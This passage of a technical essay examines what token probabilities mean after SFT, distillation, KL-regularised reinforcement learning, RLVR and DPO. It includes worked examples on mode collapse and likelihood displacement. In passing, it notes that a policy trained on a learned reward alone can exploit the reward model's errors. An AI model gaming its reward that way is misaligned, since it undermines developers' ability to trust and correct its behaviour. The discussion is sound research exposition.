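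How much of this applies to a given model depends on how it was trained. Kopiczko and colleagues list two to three passes for DeepSeek-R1 and 15 for LIMO, a model trained on a curated reasoning set. Ettinger and colleagues limited Olmo 3's Think version to two passes over more than two million examples to avoid overfitting. In the table, a second pass made little difference to top-token accuracy, so Olmo 3 Think probably memorised much less than the 32-pass models, although the learning rates and dataset sizes differ. But Ettinger and colleagues picked checkpoints by benchmark scores and informal testing, not by how accurate their probabilities were, and then took a weighted average of two checkpoints with different learning rates.

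### Demonstrations written by other models

Another model now often writes the demonstrations, a practice called distillation. The student's average loss on the teacher model's answers is lowest when its distribution $q(y \mid x)$ equals the teacher's distribution $\pi_T(y \mid x)$. The student's probability for an answer then estimates how often the teacher would give it, and human writing matters only through its effect on the teacher. The teacher may already have been trained with reinforcement learning, so a student whose own training ended with SFT can still learn a distribution shaped by a reward.

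The developer's sampling settings and filters also change the target. If the teacher splits its probability 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens, but the developer samples at a temperature of 0.6, the student's target is 0.91 to 0.09. If the developer keeps only the answers that pass some check, the target becomes

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)\, c(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_T(y' \mid x)\, c(x, y')}$$

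where $c$ is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest. Suppose the teacher solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. After filtering, the target gives all the probability to correct answers, each with 1.67 times its original share, and the 40% failure rate has disappeared from the data.

Olmo 3 has a Think version, which writes a chain of thought, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes Think's SFT data as coming from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Ettinger and colleagues report that QwQ-32B wrote most of the answers for mathematics, code and precise instruction-following, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers to chat and safety prompts. A probability from the Think SFT model is therefore closer to an estimate of QwQ-32B's behaviour after a programming task, and of DeepSeek-R1's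 after a casual question. Some of the code and instruction data was also filtered for correctness, as described above.

Think's data also includes prompts with more than one answer. About 62% of the examples for the 7B model come from collections that repeat prompts with different answers, up to 16 per prompt in the mathematics and code sets. Even 16 answers show only roughly how often a teacher takes each approach, since an approach it takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing. Long reasoning traces for the same prompt also diverge within a few sentences, and after that each context has only one continuation, as it would with a single answer per prompt.

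The Instruct version has more sources. Ettinger and colleagues started its SFT from the Think SFT model, so some influence of the first two teachers probably remains. They removed the reasoning traces from older examples and added records of tool use by several GPT models. They also report updating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with ones from GPT-4.1, although Karouzos and colleagues list all three models as sources. The meaning of a probability therefore depends on which source answered similar prompts, and a user would have to search the dataset to find out.

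If developers don't filter the teacher's answers, fine-tuning also trains the model to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Kopiczko and colleagues sorted reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B by whether the final answer was right and trained Olmo 3 7B on each group separately. After 16 passes over 400 traces, the model trained on wrong answers scored 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 23.4% for the model trained on right answers. They suggest that the wrong traces came from harder problems, which may have been more useful to train on. Training raised the probability of 400 wrong answers without lowering the score, so a good benchmark result after SFT is weak evidence that the demonstrations were correct.

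### Whether an SFT model is still a predictor

You could describe an SFT model as a predictor trained on a new corpus, because the loss is the same. A fair test of this description is to measure the model's loss on new answers from the same demonstrators in the same template. A model trained for one or two passes over a large dataset might do reasonably well. But the held-out losses in the repetition experiment show that the description becomes less accurate with each additional pass, even as the model becomes more useful.

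The new corpus is also narrow. It consists mostly of assistant replies, so low loss on it is no reason to trust the model's probabilities for user messages or newspaper articles. SFT can also change the base model's predictions substantially. In the experiments in *SRFT* (2025), which compared models by their token probabilities, SFT moved the model further from its base version than reinforcement learning did.

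The description is most accurate about how training treats each token. As in base training, the next context comes from the demonstration regardless of what the model predicted, so the loss never rewards a token for the answer it leads to. Filtering for correctness is a partial exception, because tokens enter the data only if the whole answer is judged correct.

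## Reinforcement learning: probability as a policy weighted by reward

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning rewards a token for the answer it leads to. The model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The standard version also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, often the SFT model that training started from. For a prompt $x$ and a reward $r$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

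$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra reward makes up for one nat of divergence. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers include the penalty because a policy that maximised a learned reward alone could exploit the reward model's errors. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies at every token. Training code often estimates each token's penalty as $\beta$ times the policy's log-probability minus the reference's.

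This KL divergence, called reverse KL, is an average over the policy's answers. It is large if the policy often writes answers that the reference almost never gives, and small if the policy only stops giving some of the reference's answers. For example, removing an answer that has 10% of the reference's probability, and sharing that 10% among the other answers in proportion to their probabilities, gives a divergence of only 0.105 nats.

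### The policy with the highest score

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over possible answers:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) \left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so it can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This would be a KL divergence if the terms in the denominator summed to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

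$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

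Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with reference probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. A is wrong and earns 0, while B and C are correct and earn 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^2 = 7.39$ for a correct answer and 1 for the wrong one. The products are 0.6, 2.22 and 0.74, which rescale to about 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. This policy has a mean reward of 0.83 and a divergence of 0.39 nats, so its score is 0.63. The untrained reference scores 0.40. A policy that always answered B would have a mean reward of 1 but a divergence of 1.20 nats, so it would score just under 0.40.

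| Rewards for A, B, C | $\beta$ | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 0, 1, 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

When B and C earn the same reward, B stays three times as likely as C, however small $\beta$ is. A slightly higher reward for C changes the split a lot at $\beta = 0.1$ and much less at $\beta = 0.5$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain both facts with the log-ratio of any two answers, in which $Z$ cancels:

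$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

With rewards of 1 for B and 1.2 for C, the two answers are equally likely when $0.2/\beta = \ln 3$, which gives $\beta = 0.18$. B, the more familiar answer, is more likely when $\beta$ is larger, and C, which has the higher reward, is more likely when $\beta$ is smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues regard $\beta = 0.001$ as a common setting. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

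The probability of 0.71 for C combines how often the reference gives that answer, how much reward the answer earns and the value of $\beta$ that the developer chose. It does not mean that 71% of writers would answer C, or that C has a 71% chance of being correct, since B and C are both correct in this example.

### From whole answers to single tokens

The same result holds for single tokens. Under $\pi^*$, the probability of beginning an answer with certain tokens is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete answers that begin that way:

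$$\pi^*(y_{\le t}) = \frac{1}{Z} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t}) \, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[ e^{r/\beta} \mid y_{\le t} \right]$$

The expectation is over the ways in which the reference model might finish the answer. Dividing this by the same expression for one token fewer gives the next-token probability:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[ e^{r/\beta} \mid y_{\le t} \right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[ e^{r/\beta} \mid y_{<t} \right]}$$

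Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, derive an equivalent formula for any function that scores complete texts. The formula multiplies the token's old probability by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over continuations after that token, then divides by the same average over continuations from all possible next tokens.

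Suppose a solution can begin with "Let" or "Since", each with a reference probability of 0.5. The reference model reaches a correct answer, worth a reward of 1, in 90% of cases after "Let" and 30% after "Since". With $\beta = 0.5$, the averages are $0.1 + 0.9 \times 7.39 = 6.75$ and $0.7 + 0.3 \times 7.39 = 2.92$, so the new probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30. The two words may have been equally natural openings, but their new probabilities also depend on how often each leads to a correct answer.

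The new probabilities are still not success rates. Under the best policy, the probabilities of later tokens change too, so answers that begin with "Since" end correctly 76% of the time instead of 30%, and those that begin with "Let" 99% of the time. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probabilities of opening with "Since" and "Let" approach 0.75 and 0.25, the shares of the reference model's correct answers that begin with each word.

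The correct quantity for weighting each token is its soft value, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that this runs from the mean reward when $\beta$ is large to the maximum reward when $\beta$ is small. If the factor for each token were instead $e$ to the power of its mean reward divided by $\beta$, "Let" would get 0.77 instead of 0.70. *Q♯* presents a training method built on this distinction and criticises earlier methods for guiding the model with the mean reward.

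Low values of $\beta$ therefore favour tokens whose continuations vary more in reward. Suppose two tokens have the same reference probability and the same mean reward, but continuations of the first always earn 0.5, while continuations of the second earn 0 or 1 with equal probability under the reference model. The best policy gives the second token a probability of 0.61 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$, if these are the only two options. The second token gets more probability because the policy also controls the later tokens and can steer towards the continuations that earn 1.

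A token that makes no difference to the expected value of $e^{r/\beta}$ keeps its reference probability exactly. If "big" and "large" lead to correct solutions equally often, $\pi^*$ divides its probability between them just as the SFT model did. At the optimum, many token probabilities would still be estimates of the earlier training data, while others would depend more on the reward the answer is expected to earn. Comparing a token's log-probability with the reference model's would show which kind it is, but the log-probability alone doesn't. DPO builds on this comparison.

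Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real model. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exact token scores can be calculated backwards from the last token, but the amount of computation grows like $V^T$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and answers of up to $T$ tokens. The paper describes reinforcement learning as a way to approximate the result with an ordinary next-token model. The formula shows that next-token probabilities can in principle encode a plan for the whole answer, but not how well a trained network approximates those probabilities.

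### The reference as prior, the reward as evidence

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the tuned model approximates the posterior.

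*Soft Policy Optimization* makes the evidence concrete by setting the reward to 0 for success and −1 for failure. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change $\pi^*$, but it puts $e^{r/\beta}$ between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the probability of an event. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, this event can be a noisy signal that always appears after a correct answer and appears after a wrong one with probability 0.135. If the signal appears, Bayes' rule gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21, as before. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of a false signal also approaches zero, and the posterior approaches the reference model's distribution conditioned on a correct answer. SFT on the reference model's own answers, with the wrong ones filtered out, has the same target.

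On this reading, a tuned model's probability is still a kind of prediction of what the reference model would have written, given that the answer passed some noisy test. Hubinger and colleagues similarly count both prompting and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as ways to condition a predictive model, though they are unsure that prediction is the best framework for RLHF.

With the right reward, reinforcement learning can produce any distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the reward measures how far the reference underweights each output, and the optimum matches the desired distribution exactly. To change the reference's probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 at $\beta = 0.5$, the rewards could be −0.55, 0.26 and 0.55. A developer could in theory use reinforcement learning to make a model better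 at predicting text, but human preferences and correctness checks don't supply rewards of this form.

Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian reading to explain why reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty makes text repetitive and less fluent, while some divergence-minimising methods outside reinforcement learning do about as well as the penalised version. They conclude that the method works because it matches a distribution, and that maximising reward is incidental. Their examples of degeneration come from tasks such as translation, summarisation and dialogue. Later work with verifiable rewards weakens the argument, since some of it drops the KL term and still improves accuracy, although the range of answers may shrink.

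There are several reasons not to treat the probabilities of an actual RLHF or RLVR model as a posterior. One is that the strength of the evidence is a design choice. At $\beta = 0.1$, a correct answer counts for 22,026 times as much as a wrong one, and at $\beta = 0.5$ for 7.4 times as much, even though the observations are the same. Another is that the reward may be wrong. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want and that policies can exploit its mistakes. They cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons, so even if a reward model fit the labels perfectly, it would be unclear whose preferences the evidence represents.

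The prior can also make the posterior overconfident. If an SFT model has memorised its demonstrations and assigns probability 0.99 to one of two good styles, equal rewards keep that 99 to 1 ratio in $\pi^*$, even if the demonstrators had no preference between the styles.

Most importantly, training may stop far from the optimum. Suppose the reference model gives the only correct answer a probability of one in a million. At $\beta = 0.05$, the formula raises it to 0.998. But if training samples eight answers each time it visits the prompt, the starting policy would need about 125,000 visits on average to produce the correct answer once, and the answer earns no reward until then. Updates on other prompts might raise its probability sooner, but the formula does not describe that effect. Korbak and colleagues also note that in an earlier RLHF experiment, reward grew roughly in proportion to the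 square root of the KL divergence throughout training, which the Bayesian account does not yet explain.

The Bayesian reading helps separate two ways a tuned model can go wrong. The target distribution might not describe what people want, or training might fail to approximate the target. Only the first problem can be studied from the formula.

### What happens without the KL penalty

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites two 2025 papers that recommend removing the KL penalty from RLVR because it is too conservative for long chains of thought. Without the penalty, the objective contains no reference model to serve as the prior in the Bayesian interpretation. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the objective is then just the probability of a correct answer.

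In the three-answer example, a policy gets the maximum score of 1 whether it splits its probability 0.75 to 0.25 between B and C, splits it evenly, always answers B or always answers C. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove in general that every policy with all its probability on correct answers is equally good under the RLVR objective. How such a policy divides probability among the correct answers is therefore a by-product of the training process.

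Reinforcement learning usually makes common correct answers more common. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. All correct answers in the group have the same advantage, but one that appears more often in the samples contributes more to the update.

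Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the effect for a simplified policy that has one logit per answer and follows the gradient exactly, without sampling noise:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, and $a_i$ is its reward minus the policy's mean reward. Two correct answers have the same $a$, so the more probable one pulls ahead. Solving the equation from the earlier starting point, with rewards of 0, 1 and 1, gives these probabilities:

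| Probability of a correct answer | A | B | C | Ratio of B to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 (start) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 24 |

The KL-regularised optimum would have kept the ratio at 3. Without the penalty, the ratio grows eightfold, even though B and C always earn the same reward. It triples in the last step alone, from 90% to 99% correct.

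For equally rewarded answers, Sinha and colleagues' equation does not fully support their claim that this growth is exponential and ends in collapse whatever the regularisation. As wrong answers disappear, the mean reward approaches 1 and $a$ approaches zero, so the ratio grows ever more slowly. The equation also covers only the plain expected reward. A KL penalty replaces each reward with $r - \beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which falls as an answer's probability rises relative to its reference probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, C in the middle row of the table would have an effective reward of 1.00 and B 0.90, and with enough training the simplified policy would return to a ratio of 3. With $\beta = 0.001$, the difference would be 0.001, which noise could easily outweigh.

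Sampling makes concentration worse. Lochab and colleagues trained a small policy with three correct outputs and no KL penalty so they could see every probability exactly. GRPO concentrated the probability on the output that was most likely at the start. When all outputs started out equally likely, chance differences in the first samples grew until one arbitrary output dominated. An answer also stops receiving direct reinforcement once it is too rare to appear in the samples. At a probability of 0.04, C would be missing from 72% of groups of eight samples, and C loses probability whenever B appears in a group without it.

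### Why reinforcement learning concentrates probability

Sinha and colleagues blame expected reward itself, but others blame the direction of the KL divergence. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that reverse KL penalises the policy for giving answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but not for dropping valid answers that the reference would give. In its experiments, performance fell as forward KL, which averages over the reference's answers, grew much larger. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that policy-gradient methods such as GRPO implicitly minimise reverse KL to a target that puts all its probability on the single highest-reward answer. But when many answers share the top reward, as in most RLVR, the target does not single out one of them.

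GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the KL divergence does not explain why a tuned language model concentrates on one peak. A model flexible enough to represent a distribution with two peaks will fit both with either divergence. The direction matters when the model is too simple, as when you fit a single bell curve to two peaks. Minimising reverse KL then puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it across both. They argue that language models are flexible enough to fit several peaks if the target $\pi^*$ has them. With a small $\beta$ and slightly different rewards, the target usually has only one.

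A forward KL penalty changes the best policy, but doesn't always make it more varied. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives C a probability of 0.81 under a forward penalty, compared with 0.71 under the usual reverse penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best-rewarded strategy also gets nearly all the probability under a forward penalty when $\beta$ is small enough.

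The direction of the penalty affects how quickly this happens. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1, then with $\beta = 0.001$ the worse answer keeps a probability of about 0.005 under a forward penalty and about $10^{-43}$ under a reverse one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that the reverse penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer keeps a non-zero probability. The probabilities are indeed non-zero, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

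The target explains concentration under RLHF fairly well, because a learned reward model gives almost every answer a slightly different score. It explains concentration less well under RLVR, where correct answers earn the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so they call it concentrated even when it only keeps an imbalance from the reference. However, Dymetman cites several studies in which RLVR models solved fewer problems than their base models when given many attempts. The target cannot produce that result on the training prompts. With rewards of 0 and 1, $\pi^*$ gives every correct answer at least its reference probability, so the chance of at least one success in many attempts cannot fall. Either those models did not reach the target, or they solved fewer problems because training on some prompts changed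 their answers to others.

Dymetman's explanation is that a network with limited parameters can only approximate the target. In his toy example, five answers have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. He compares two imperfect policies. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer a probability of 0.88. For $\beta$ below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher because its five-percentage-point gain in accuracy outweighs its larger divergence from the reference. If concentrating on one reliable method is the easiest way for a network to become more accurate, lowering $\beta$ will encourage that concentration.

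The direction of the KL divergence still matters when the model cannot fit every peak, because reverse KL then drops some of them. GX-Chen and colleagues assume the model can fit them all. Whether a language model is flexible enough probably depends on the task. It can easily represent a 75/25 split between two words, but getting the right proportions of several proof strategies across millions of prompts is much harder. Dymetman suggests minimising the forward KL instead, from the reference conditioned on correctness to the policy, which rewards covering all the correct answers. This amounts to SFT on samples from the conditioned reference. Dymetman has a stake in this approach because he co-authored work that pursues it.

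*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) adds that most RLVR updates are on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so further updates can barely improve its coverage of that problem. They can still sharpen the distribution, as in the step from 90% to 99% correct in the table.

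Three groups have tested their explanations by changing the training signal. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good answers that are unlikely under the reference model, Lochab and colleagues penalise an uneven split among the correct answers, and Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. All report more varied answers with little or no loss of quality. In tests on grids with several equally good end points, Sinha and colleagues' change cut the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003 on a two-dimensional grid, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 on a four-dimensional one. These results don't settle the dispute, because all three changes move probability from common good answers to rare ones, which would help whichever explanation is right.

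A more direct test is to keep the KL penalty and check whether equally rewarded answers stay in their reference proportions, as they should if the target alone determines the result. Lochab and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Gai and others, which found that RLVR with the penalty amplified the reference model's imbalance among correct answers. If that holds generally, the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities in a tuned model depends on how training proceeded as well as on the reference and the reward, even when the developer used a KL penalty.

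## Direct preference optimisation: what the ratio to the reference model measures

DPO aims for the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method by taking the formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ and solving it for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

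The reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the tuned probability to the reference probability, plus a constant for each prompt.

In the earlier example, answers A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 1, and $\beta$ was 0.5. The best policy changed their probabilities from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. Multiplying the log-ratios by $\beta$ gives −0.63, 0.37 and 0.37, and adding the constant, 0.63, gives back the rewards. B and C have the same log-ratio although B is three times as likely, because the ratio removes the reference model's preference for B.

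The constant differs between prompts, so a log-ratio of 0.37 could belong to the best answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another. Computing either the constant or $\pi^*$ is infeasible for a real model.

### The loss and what it leaves free

DPO avoids the constant by training on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. A reward difference of 1 means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels in the difference, and the loss is

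$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The DPO loss is a cross-entropy for predicting which of two answers an annotator picks. If many annotators compared the same two answers and 79% picked $y_w$, the loss would be lowest when $\sigma$ equalled 0.79. When a pair has only one label, as is common, a wider gap always lowers the loss for that pair.

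Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −22. Training starts from the reference model, so both log-ratios are initially zero and the loss is 0.693. For each of the three policies below the reference model in the table, the gap between the log-ratios has grown to 13 nats, so their losses are equal at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Loss |
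| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | −20 | −22 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | −25 | −40 | 0.241 |
| Only the rejected answer falls | −20 | −35 | 0.241 |
| Only the preferred answer rises | −7 | −22 | 0.241 |

In the second row, the loss has fallen even though the preferred answer has become about 148 times less likely, because the rejected answer has become about 66 million times less likely. The loss constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios, not the absolute log-probabilities. The third row illustrates a point from *Rethinking DPO* (2025), that training can lower the loss just by making the rejected answer less likely, whatever the probability of the preferred one.

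A fall in the preferred answer's probability can be correct. In the earlier example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 1.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, people would prefer B to A, but the best policy lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.29 because C is better than both. Whether the fall does harm depends on which answers gain probability.

### Where the freed probability goes

The two answers in the table began with a combined probability of about two billionths, so the amount they lose is trivial. But training changes parameters that also set the probabilities of many similar answers, so these can all fall together. The DPO loss doesn't specify which other answers should become more likely.

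Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred answers' log-probabilities likelihood displacement. To rule out complicated causes, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. These are some of the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

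| Model | Trained preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes; No after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah; other forms of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never; other forms of Sure |

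The largest fall in probability looks harmless, because the tokens that gained probability were "yes" with different spacing or capitalisation. Adding up the probabilities of all forms of the word would hide much of the change. But training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

The loss alone can't be the cause. If every answer had its own logit, a DPO step on one pair would raise the preferred logit and lower the rejected one by the same amount, so the preferred answer would always gain probability. In a language model, each logit is the dot product of the token's vector and a vector the network computes from the context, called the hidden embedding. A step on a pair where No is preferred to Never moves the hidden embedding in the direction of No's vector minus Never's.

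Suppose the token vectors lie on one axis from agreement to disagreement, with Yes at −1, No at 1 and Never at 2. No minus Never is −1, which points towards Yes. A step of −1 changes the logits by +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never.

| | Yes | No | Never | Ratio of No to Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| After one step | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 23 |
| After two steps | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 63 |

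The loss falls at every step, and the model ends up answering Yes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues derive the same mechanism for real token vectors, which have thousands of dimensions. The preferred token tends to lose probability when its vector is similar to the rejected token's, and tokens gain probability when their vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

For longer answers, they measure similarity with a score called CHES:

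$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings along the preferred and rejected answers. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs chosen at different levels of the score. The higher the score, the more the preferred answers' log-probabilities fell, and with the lowest scores they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a cause, did not predict the falls.

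The theory assumes that hidden embeddings can be adjusted freely, so this test on real networks is important support for it. The score doesn't predict whether the answers that gain probability will be good or bad.

### Refusals and later work on displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests, but displacement made the models refuse less often. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge marked each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to other answers and used a reward model to break ties. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, so most pairs resembled No and Never. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised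 refusal rates instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but improved refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

Some researchers think displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved benchmark results. It is more likely to do harm in mathematics, because few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

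Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From r to Q* that the log-probability of the preferred answers should fall if the reference model was trained by SFT on those same answers. The average log-ratio over the reference's own answers is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. If the reference reproduces the distribution of preferred answers, their average log-probability therefore has to fall. In their experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, it did fall when the model had first been through SFT, but without SFT the log-ratios of the preferred answers stayed above zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because Razin, Malladi and colleagues also found that preferred answers lost probability (displacement) in base models that had skipped SFT. The identity also doesn't determine how far the log-probability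 falls or which answers gain probability.

Another account starts from the downward push on rejected answers. Lowering one token's log-probability raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the third with a step size of 1. The new probabilities are 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002, so the second token loses about half its probability although training pushed down only the third. *MaPPO* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, where DPO lowers the probability of everything except the most confident answer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the pattern in Pythia-410M, a small model, where both answers in a pair could become less likely while outputs the model was already confident in became more likely.

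Squeezing can't explain the one-token experiments, where the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same context. Raising the preferred token's probability pushes the other logits down, but lowering the rejected token's probability pushes them up by the same amount. In longer answers, the contexts differ after the first word that isn't shared, so these effects no longer cancel. Similar embeddings and squeezing may therefore both contribute to displacement in ordinary DPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to prediction errors that grow fastest where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimiser that limits this.

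Another remedy for displacement is to change the penalty. The usual KL divergence averages $t \log t$ over the reference's answers, where $t$ is the ratio of tuned to reference probability. This function is lowest at $t \approx 0.37$, where an answer has lost about 63% of its original probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that avoiding displacement requires a function whose minimum is at $t = 1$ or above, but not that such a function is enough. Its new loss reduced displacement, but the main experiments used one model and one dataset.

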